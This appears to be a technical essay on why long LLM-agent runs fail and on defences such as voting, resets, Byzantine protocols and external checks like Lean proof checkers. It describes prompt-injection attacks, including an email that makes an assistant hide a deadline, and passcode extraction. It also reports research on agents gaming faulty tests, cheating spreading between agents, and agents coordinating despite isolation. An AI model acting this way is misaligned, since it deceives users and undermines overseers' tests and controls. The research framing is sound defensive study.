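*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a way to explain the data without any hazard rate. It treats the time a human needs for a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating. The agent's odds of success depend on the ratio of its strength to the task's. With β = 1, METR's curve gives exactly such odds, T to t. On this view, a four-hour task is harder than a one-hour task but need not contain more opportunities for error.

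None of these curves helps much in predicting how an agent would perform over a million easy steps. METR states that its horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work, and that 1,000 separate one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task. Solving the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks takes a person a very long time, but no move is harder than the others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, considers independent errors at a constant rate a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. The alternative it describes is that some runs go well and others derail completely, for reasons that researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

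### A few key decisions

Perhaps most steps hardly matter and a few decide the outcome. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this argument about the tokens of a long text. If k of n tokens are key ones with error rate e_key and the rest have a much lower error rate e_non, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite studies in which only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend strongly on distant context or change a model's decision. They assume that k grows more slowly than n, and that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates.

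When applied to steps, the argument depends on how fast the number of key steps, k, grows with the total number of steps, n. If each key step fails 1 per cent of the time and the other steps never fail, a task with at most 100 key steps succeeds at least 37 per cent of the time, however long it is. If k is the square root of n, a task of 10,000 steps has 100 key steps and succeeds 37 per cent of the time, but a task of a million steps has 1,000 key steps and succeeds 0.004 per cent of the time. If a fixed share of the steps are key, the success rate again falls exponentially with length, but more slowly than if every step were key.

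Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data. Their assumption about e_non is also doubtful for agents. Context makes the next token more predictable, but after a wrong decision the predictable text is text that continues from that decision. They describe this kind of fluent but wrong text in their paper.

The trajectories Rahman and colleagues examined partly support the idea. Reasoning and planning errors were the first mistake in 46 per cent of failed runs, while invalid commands were mostly consequences of earlier errors. But in about 43 per cent of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

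If key decisions come early, the hazard can actually fall within a task, because an agent that has chosen a sound plan is less likely to fail in the steps that follow. A developer could then use most of the votes on the plan. But a model's most common answer may be wrong at the planning stage, and voting cannot correct that. In other tasks, every step is key. In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, one wrong move at any point would have ended MAKER's error-free run.

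### Starting each step from a fresh prompt

MAKER's fresh prompts avoid both growing contexts and recorded mistakes, and several experiments support this approach. Sinha and colleagues found that removing history reduced self-conditioning. Du and colleagues had a model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the problem came with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this method raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that, in real conversations, one-sentence summaries of a model's earlier replies often worked as well as the full replies and used about an eighth of the context.

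A reset is safe only if the new prompt contains everything that matters for the next step. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position and the last move are enough. When an agent is debugging a complex system, the prompt must also include which repairs have already failed and why, or the agent may try them again. Li and colleagues found that removing a model's replies raised scores by 0.22 on function-calling tasks but lowered them by 0.13 on programming tasks. A reset can also remove conventions and users' later corrections, unless someone writes them into the prompt or a file.

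The best interval between resets depends on how much each one loses. Take the rising hazard from the first table, which starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by 0.0004 percentage points per step. Suppose that a reset returns it to 0.1 per cent, but drops some essential detail with probability c and so ruins the run. With a reset every m steps, the average hazard per step is about

0.001 + 0.000002m + c/m

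If c is zero, resetting at every step is best, and a 1,000-step run succeeds 37 per cent of the time. If c is 0.5 per cent, resetting at every step lowers the success rate to 0.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without resets. Resetting every 50 steps is then best, with a success rate of 30 per cent.

Better summaries lower c, and a program can vote on summaries as it can on any other output. But a summary that repeats a wrong assumption passes it on, makes it sound more authoritative, and leaves out the evidence that might have exposed it.

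## Random, Byzantine and adversarial faults

The same number of faults does much more harm when an opponent chooses where they fall. Suppose a program takes nine samples at each of a million steps and follows the majority, and 1 per cent of the nine million samples are wrong. If these 90,000 wrong samples fall at random, the run has about a 99 per cent chance of having no wrong step. If an opponent places them, five on one step are enough to spoil the run, and all 90,000 can spoil 18,000 steps.

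### Where faults occur and who chooses the wrong output

Fault models differ in what limits the places where faults occur, and in who chooses the wrong output:

| Fault model | What limits where faults occur | Who chooses the wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Each part fails at a fixed rate, whatever the others do | Chance |
| Local stochastic noise | Any k given places all fail with probability at most pᵏ | An opponent |
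| Byzantine faults | An opponent picks the faulty parts, but at most f of them | An opponent, who may send different messages to different receivers |
| Unlimited adversary | Nothing | An opponent |

Redundancy cannot help against an unlimited adversary, who can corrupt every copy. At the other extreme, faulty parts only fall silent, and f + 1 copies are enough to tolerate f faults because any answer that arrives is right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* uses this mild model, in which agents may abstain, checks may return nothing and messages may get lost, but no agent receives a false message. Its theory excludes confidently wrong messages and correlated failures.

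The analysis of MAKER falls between independent and local stochastic noise. Meyerson and colleagues assume that samples go wrong at random and that all the wrong ones agree, which is the worst case for a vote. An adversary who could rewrite the wrong samples therefore could not make the vote fail more often than their formula predicts. The adversary could make the failures more harmful, for example by replacing a command that misspells a directory's name with one that deletes the directory.

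Their analysis does not allow for an opponent who can change the error rate. Anyone who can raise a step's error rate above one half can decide the outcome of that step.

### Why three generals cannot survive one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. Traitors may say anything to anyone. All loyal lieutenants must still follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

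With three generals, one traitor is enough to make agreement impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. Likewise, a second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them until Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

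In a group of four generals, one commander and three lieutenants, the loyal ones can agree on a decision even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false one, so he follows the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

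Tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If a method worked with 3f, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would then control f parts, which the method can handle, so three generals could tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

The difficulty comes from the traitors' ability to misreport what others said. If generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, two lieutenants who receive conflicting orders from the commander can compare them and know that he is the traitor. With signatures, loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. A majority vote among the generals' own opinions still needs more loyal generals than traitors, so with f traitors there must be at least 2f + 1 generals.

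A trusted vote counter, such as MAKER's, also reduces the requirement to 2f + 1. Every sample goes to that one counter, so no sample can give different answers to different receivers, and f + 1 right votes outnumber f wrong ones. Under first-to-ahead-by-k voting, a wrong answer needs at least k votes to win. With k = 3, the right answer therefore wins even if an adversary writes two of the votes, provided all the others are right.

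### Ordinary mistakes that act like lies

Most agent errors are not caused by an adversary. When gpt-4.1-mini read a list of disks from the wrong end, for example, nothing made the mistake happen on the move where it would do the most damage. But a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, and an agent that receives one may not be able to tell whether the error was deliberate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the agreed procedure but give wrong answers, from adversarial agents, which may do anything. It counts both as Byzantine because other agents cannot tell them apart by their messages.

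An agent can give contradictory answers to different receivers without intending to deceive them. If two other agents separately ask it which time format to use, each reply is a new sample. When the agent chooses UTC 60 per cent of the time and local time 40 per cent, the two will get different answers 48 per cent of the time. Writing one answer into a shared file prevents this, and the same method works for other conventions.

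Lamport and colleagues considered a similar remedy for computers, having all processors read an input from the same wire. This can fail because a faulty part may send a weak signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Different agents can likewise interpret an ambiguous note in a shared file differently.

### Groups that have to agree

The proofs about generals assume that the loyal ones follow their algorithm exactly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested what happens when language models have only general instructions. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The game succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

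The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, yet only 41.6 per cent of 600 games without traitors succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Mentioning that there might be traitors reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

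Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest agents. The games succeeded even less often, mostly because they ran out of time; the honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule probably contributed to the delays, because if four traitors never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so in the same round. These traitors were weaker than Lamport's because they had to send the same message to everyone.

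These results come from two small models and one kind of traitor. They are a good reason to leave agreement to ordinary code. When there are no traitors, code could solve the game in one round by making every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The results are weaker evidence about long runs with a trusted vote counter. Stalls also do less harm than wrong results, since a program can detect a stall and restart the step.

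### Groups with faulty members

Some experiments in which language models seem to tolerate more faults than the Byzantine bounds allow use "faulty" agents that are often right. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report good results with six faulty agents out of seven, whereas classical methods with unsigned messages tolerate only two. The faulty agents in their first experiments were a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, alongside one GPT-4o-mini. On school mathematics problems, with every agent connected to every other, the seven agents averaged 63 per cent accuracy before exchanging messages. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the "faulty" ones must have been right about 57 per cent of the time.

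In a second experiment, only one agent in seven (14 per cent) was right at the start, on average, yet the groups chose the right answer to all ten questions. This system estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activations and favoured the most confident answer. The bounds assume that loyal agents have no such trusted signal and must rely on messages alone. Zheng and colleagues also picked the ten questions to separate strong models from weak ones, so success on them does not guarantee success in the worst case.

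A second version of their method asks each agent to state its own confidence, which a dishonest agent can falsify. Lee and colleagues tested this on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, using four honest copies of GPT-5.6-Sol and three adversarial agents that gave a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. The honest agents solved every problem on their own, but after six rounds of confidence-weighted discussion, they were right only 10 per cent of the time.

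Lee and colleagues' own method does not use what agents say about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The honest agents using this method were right 93 per cent of the time after the discussion.

A plain vote with a trusted counter would have done better than either discussion. Seven agents are just enough to outvote three traitors (2f + 1, with f = 3), and the four honest agents began with the right answer to every problem, so they would have won every vote. Discussion is more useful when some honest agents are weak. Lee and colleagues tested their method on groups of seven agents running smaller models, with all agents connected and one adversarial. It raised the weak agents' accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 55 per cent and the strong agents' accuracy from 68 to 72 per cent.

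Their adversarial agents used only one tactic, and the method depends on agents recognising a good answer. An agent that is confidently wrong may discard the answers that would have corrected it. If the scores come from other agents, an opponent can corrupt those too. Jo and Park (2025) simulated collusion between faulty workers and faulty evaluators in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. The workers changed numbers and inserted advertisements, and the evaluators gave those answers 100 points and the honest ones zero.

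### Text written by an attacker

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how many agents would be faulty. An outsider may be able to make all of them faulty through prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email instructed an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

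Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers usually know less. But an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 63 per cent.

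Voting helps against weak injections. If a text causes 8.5 per cent of samples to obey it, and the others agree on the right action, voting until one action leads by three votes reduces the attacker's chance of success to 0.08 per cent. If the text works on 60 per cent of samples, the same vote raises that chance to 77 per cent. An attacker therefore looks for a text that makes the harmful action the most common answer. The published rates are averages over many different texts, so they do not show how often the most effective ones work.

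This is a common-cause fault, because every copy that reads the text faces the same attack. A Byzantine protocol that tolerates f faulty copies out of n gives no protection if the text makes nearly all n of them faulty. Using several models makes the attacker's task harder, but some attack strategies in the competition worked across model families and on 21 of the 41 scenarios. This result may overstate how easily attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on another.

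Lamport and colleagues' analysis of computer systems suggests a better defence. Agreement among processors ensures that they all use the same input, but that input may still be wrong. For an important input, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate input devices, such as more than one radar. An agent that pays invoices could similarly confirm a change of bank details through a source that the invoice's sender does not control. The limit f then applies to corrupt sources, and all samples that read the same invoice count as one source.

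MAKER avoids prompt injection because no outside text enters its prompts, but few agents that do office work can avoid reading what strangers write.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some harmful outputs come from the agent itself. In reward hacking, an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a program or person grades its work. Unlike a random fault, which occurs regardless of whether the check would catch it, the agent's wrong output is selected because the check will accept it. A test that catches 99.9 per cent of ordinary mistakes may therefore catch none of these.

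If agents cheated independently, redundancy could still limit the damage. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether they do in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade treating the test's inputs as a special case and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

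GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Experiments that changed only the record give the clearest evidence that one agent's cheat causes others. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Luna's starting rate was so high because the instructions in this experiment included a sentence stating that programs which pass the visible tests are accepted, which was enough to encourage cheating.

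Detecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

Vaid also planted one cheater and 64 agents that always submitted honest work in networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours. On one problem, 11 per cent of the remaining agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30 per cent cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. A design that allowed for one faulty agent would have faced more than fifty by the end.

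Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Honest agents could also warn others, which a gate in a noisy circuit cannot do. In one experiment with a cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. If the record also showed that the cheat had been accepted, a warning was much less effective, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

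Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Cheating has also arisen and spread without being planted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), it spread among a group of mathematical agents through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

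Isolating agents would prevent such spread only if the isolation worked. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in one evaluation had communicated and coordinated, although they were meant to be isolated. It is hard to say how much they influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that they probably would not have found the means to communicate unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In that case, a shared inclination to cheat explains part of what looks like contagion. Both contagion and a shared inclination make joint failures more common than they would be if faults were independent.

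More connections can therefore help or harm. *ResMAS* (2026) found that when agents fail at random, adding agents and links makes groups more resilient. But the same links can spread cheating or an injected instruction from agent to agent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) adds that shared memory makes such damage much harder to undo than in a single agent. Byzantine protocols usually assume a fixed limit on the number of faulty members, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of faulty members can grow while the system is running.

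### How pessimistic to be

With a Byzantine model, a designer does not need to know why agents fail. As long as at most f agents are faulty, the guarantee covers slips, misreadings and deliberate lies alike, and it does not depend on which wrong answers a new version of a language model tends to give. Lamport and colleagues concluded that such protection can use fewer resources only if designers make assumptions about the type of failure, and that they cannot make those assumptions when a system needs extremely high reliability.

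For narrow steps, this much caution is wasteful. Suppose each sample has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and a run of a million steps must have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. Voting until one answer leads by four takes about 4.1 samples per step, and a fixed majority vote takes nine. If the agents had to reach agreement through unsigned messages, each step would need 16 agents to make the chance of more than five being faulty low enough. Lamport and colleagues' original algorithm would then use more than 3.6 million messages to agree on a single value. The extra agents and messages are unnecessary when one program writes the prompts and counts the votes.

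The Byzantine model can also be too optimistic about agents. It allows faulty parts to do anything, but it limits how many there are. If 16 copies of one model have the same wrong modal answer, most or all of them will be faulty on that step, and the protocol will help them agree on the wrong answer. Using different models helps only partly, because they still share many mistakes. So the main uncertainty for agents is usually the number of faulty parts, f, which a Byzantine protocol takes as given.

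One system can use different fault models for different steps. MAKER's assumptions are reasonable for a step with a fixed prompt, no outside text and a tested error rate. Agents that exchange messages need protection against false messages, and a limit on the number of faulty agents, f, is credible only if something prevents faults from spreading. When a step reads text from strangers, the designer should assume that an attacker may control every sample and restrict what the step can do. For example, a step that reads incoming invoices could be allowed to propose payments but not to make them.

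## External checks in place of votes

Von Neumann could correct noisy organs only with other noisy organs. An agent's model also makes mistakes, but the computer around it stores data, counts votes and runs programs almost without error. This gives an agent's designer several means of correction that von Neumann lacked.

An agent can store state more reliably than von Neumann's noisy machine. His memory organ gradually loses its bit, so the machine has to correct even the lines that only hold a value. A file that an agent saves at step 10 is still the same at step 900,000 unless something changes it, so only the agent's steps need correction.

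A program can also save a copy of the agent's files and restore it when later work goes wrong. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.99, and a reliable test after every m steps shows whether any of them was wrong. If the program repeats each stretch of m steps until it passes, a stretch takes m/0.99ᵐ steps on average, which is about 11 steps when m is 10, 273 when m is 100 and 23 million when m is 1,000. Without tests, a million-step task would almost never finish free of errors, but with a test every ten steps, it can be completed correctly in about 1.1 million steps.

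An external check, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker, tests an output without relying on the model's own votes. The check has to catch errors before the agent acts or saves its work, because rollback cannot undo a sent email or a payment, and any error the check misses is also in the saved copy.

### How a check changes the odds

The odds of an output are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. *Odds Law* takes its name from a rule about how a check changes them:

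odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of right outputs / pass rate of wrong outputs)

Suppose a generator is right 90 per cent of the time, and a checker passes 99 per cent of right outputs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 outputs, the checker passes 891 of the 900 right ones and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so 99.4 per cent of the accepted outputs are right. The check multiplies the odds that an output is right by 19.8, the ratio of the two pass rates, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 178 to 1. The system discards the other 104 outputs and generates new ones.

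If several checks err independently of one another, their ratios multiply:

| Generator is right | Wrong after one check | Wrong after two | Wrong after five | Attempts per accepted output, with five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.003% | 3 in a billion | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 4 in 100 million | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.25% | 3 in 10 million | 2.1 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2% | 3 in a million | 10.5 |
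| 1% | 83% | 20% | 3 in 100,000 | 105 |

With a generator that is right 90 per cent of the time, five such checks are enough for a 96 per cent chance of completing a million steps.

The lower rows show the main advantage of checks over voting. When a generator is right only 10 per cent of the time, its right outputs may lose every vote but still pass the checks, so the low success rate only means that more attempts are needed. For the £12.70 invoice, where voting made the rounding error more likely, one check with the pass rates above would raise the share of right amounts from 20 to 83 per cent, provided the checker did not also misread the rounding rule.

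Checking can also take fewer model calls than voting. *Odds Law* considers a generator that is right 55 per cent of the time and checks that pass 80 per cent of right outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Five independent checks bring the error rate below one in a thousand, using an average of about 33 calls or fewer. The paper estimates that a majority vote would need about 1,400 samples and first-to-ahead-by-k voting about 350, roughly ten times as many calls as checking.

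### When a second check repeats the first

If a check passes 5 per cent of wrong outputs, each wrong output may have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each time the check runs. A second run would then catch 95 per cent of the wrong outputs that the first missed. Alternatively, the same 5 per cent may pass every time, and repeating the check would catch none of them. For example, a test suite with no negative inputs will always accept a program that fails only on negative numbers.

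Most checks probably fall between these two cases. Suppose 1 per cent of wrong outputs always pass and the rest pass about 4 per cent of the time, which again gives an average of 5 per cent. For the generator that is right 90 per cent of the time, the error rate falls to about 0.1 per cent after three checks and then stops falling. A million-step run would contain about a thousand errors, all of the kind that always pass the check.

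*Odds Law* proves that when all the checks use the same evidence, no combination of them can outperform the best possible judgement from that evidence. A further check is therefore most useful when it uses new evidence.

### Checks ranked by independence

The following table ranks common checks by how little they share with the generator:

| Check | What it may share with the generator | What can still pass |
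|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Nothing, if someone else fixed the formal statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Compiler | Nothing | Any well-formed program, including one that computes the wrong thing |
| Test suite | A misreading of the task, if the same model wrote the tests | Errors on inputs that nobody tested |
| Simulation | Simplifying assumptions about the world | Errors that depend on what the simulation leaves out |
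| A different model | Training data and common misconceptions | Errors that look plausible to both models |
| The same model | Everything except the prompt and the random draw | Most systematic errors |

A more independent check can be weaker than a less independent one. If a compiler accepts all right programs and 80 per cent of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is right by only 1.25. If a second model accepts 90 per cent of right programs and 20 per cent of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies those odds by 4.5, even though the model shares some of the generator's mistakes. Using both is better than using either one twice, because a compiler and a model usually miss different errors.

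### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Proof checkers are the strongest checks on the list. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks every inference.

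On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and there was no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

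Voting could not have made an output of this length reliable, since two samples of 17 million lines would never match. A low error rate could not have done so either. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker accepted 1,468,418 separate declarations. If each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance that all were sound would be about 10⁻⁶⁴. The checker makes this calculation irrelevant, because earlier errors, however many, waste time and computing power but cannot make an accepted proof wrong.

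Checking was also far quicker than finding the proof. The fastest checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Older versions of con-leche did not support one construction in the proof, so they stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

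A recent failure gave a reason to use several checkers. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and it passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs, and that the proof was built so that nanoda would accept the expression Lean's kernel failed to inspect. A proof written without regard to independent bugs would rarely trigger both, but a search for anything that passes can find one that does. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

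In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic, the logician Lawrence Paulson is sceptical of such duplication. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. But kernels rarely accept false proofs, so there have been few such errors to catch, which weakens this as evidence against duplication.

Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche fail, so con-ron, a translation into Rust, uses a different compiler. Both programs accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

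### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

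People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If its conditions contradict one another, for example, any conclusion follows, and an agent can produce a valid proof that has nothing to do with the problem.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was very small. The formal statement is a single line in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the one in Mathlib.

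Other statements are much harder to check. The Xena post discusses a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement was right. OpenAI released a collection of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

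A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the argument in its paper. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. In that case the formal theorem still holds, but its proof does not verify the written argument.

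Most agent tasks are not stated as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis, so an external check does not remove the problem of hidden standards and conflicting interpretations of the task.

### Models that judge models

When no program can test an output, a designer may ask a model to judge it. Li and Hai measured correlations between models' verdicts, which can be used to estimate roughly how many errors a judge would miss. For yes-or-no decisions with a 5 per cent error rate, their formula implies that an independent checker would repeat 5 per cent of the first model's errors, a model from a different family about 31 per cent, and a second sample from the same model about 54 per cent. The models they tested answered without reasoning, so judges that reason first may do better.

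In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol tested judges on answers from the same model or a similar one. GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, then read a scripted reply that insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. GPT-4o-mini judges, which saw only the problem and the final answer, approved 73 per cent of the right answers and 21 per cent of the wrong ones.

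A single verdict thus multiplied the odds by about 3.5. The full system collected six verdicts on each answer and generated a new answer if too few were favourable. Of 1,000 accepted answers, 15.6 per cent were wrong, and each used 6.6 times the resources of an unchecked one. Regeneration worked here although most of the original answers were wrong, and a vote would probably have increased the error rate.

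In a second test, a customer-service chatbot based on GPT-3.5 had instructions not to reveal a passcode. One attack extracted it in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, 3.2 per cent of accepted replies revealed it.

The second test also shows that the checkers were far from independent. Across the whole experiment, the chatbot revealed the passcode in 168 of 1,137 replies, and the checkers accepted 32 of these (19 per cent). Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their predictions match a threshold of three. If the verdicts had been independent, only about 8 per cent of the leaks would have passed with a threshold of three, and about 1 per cent with four. Some leaks evidently looked more acceptable than others. The checkers also read the attack, so it may have influenced them too.

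Watts and Sokol prove that more checking can make failures as rare as one likes if checkers approve some good output at a higher rate than every bad one. This condition resembles the positive margin in the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, but it applies to the checker, so the good output can be rare. Watts and Sokol extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. A few dozen sampled replies cannot support that failure rate, because the sample would almost certainly miss a bad reply that the model gives once in 10,000 trials and the checkers always approve.

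Judges that choose between several answers have had mixed results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared methods of choosing an answer in four multi-agent systems built from small models. An ordinary model judge scored between 1.1 points below and 0.1 points above a majority vote. A model trained to compare the arguments at the points where the agents' reasoning diverged beat the vote by 2.7 to 3.6 points on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, this model chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time.

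Repeated self-correction seems to add little once the obvious errors are gone. Yang and colleagues found in *DIANOIA* that increasing revision from one round to three raised accuracy on short Python problems from 83.6 to 84.6 per cent. This fits what Rahman and colleagues found, that agents seldom caught their first mistake when nothing was visibly broken.

### Outputs that succeed only in passing

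The odds rule assumes a fixed pass rate for wrong outputs, but repeated attempts can get a wrong output past a check even if the generator has no tendency to cheat. Suppose a step is too hard for the model, so every output is wrong, and the check passes 5 per cent of them. A program that retries after every rejection will eventually accept a wrong output, after 20 attempts on average.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk. With a limit of six, the program accepts a wrong output on 26 per cent of such hopeless steps, and stops and reports a failure on the rest. On ordinary steps, where the generator is right 90 per cent of the time, six rejections in a row happen about once in a million steps.

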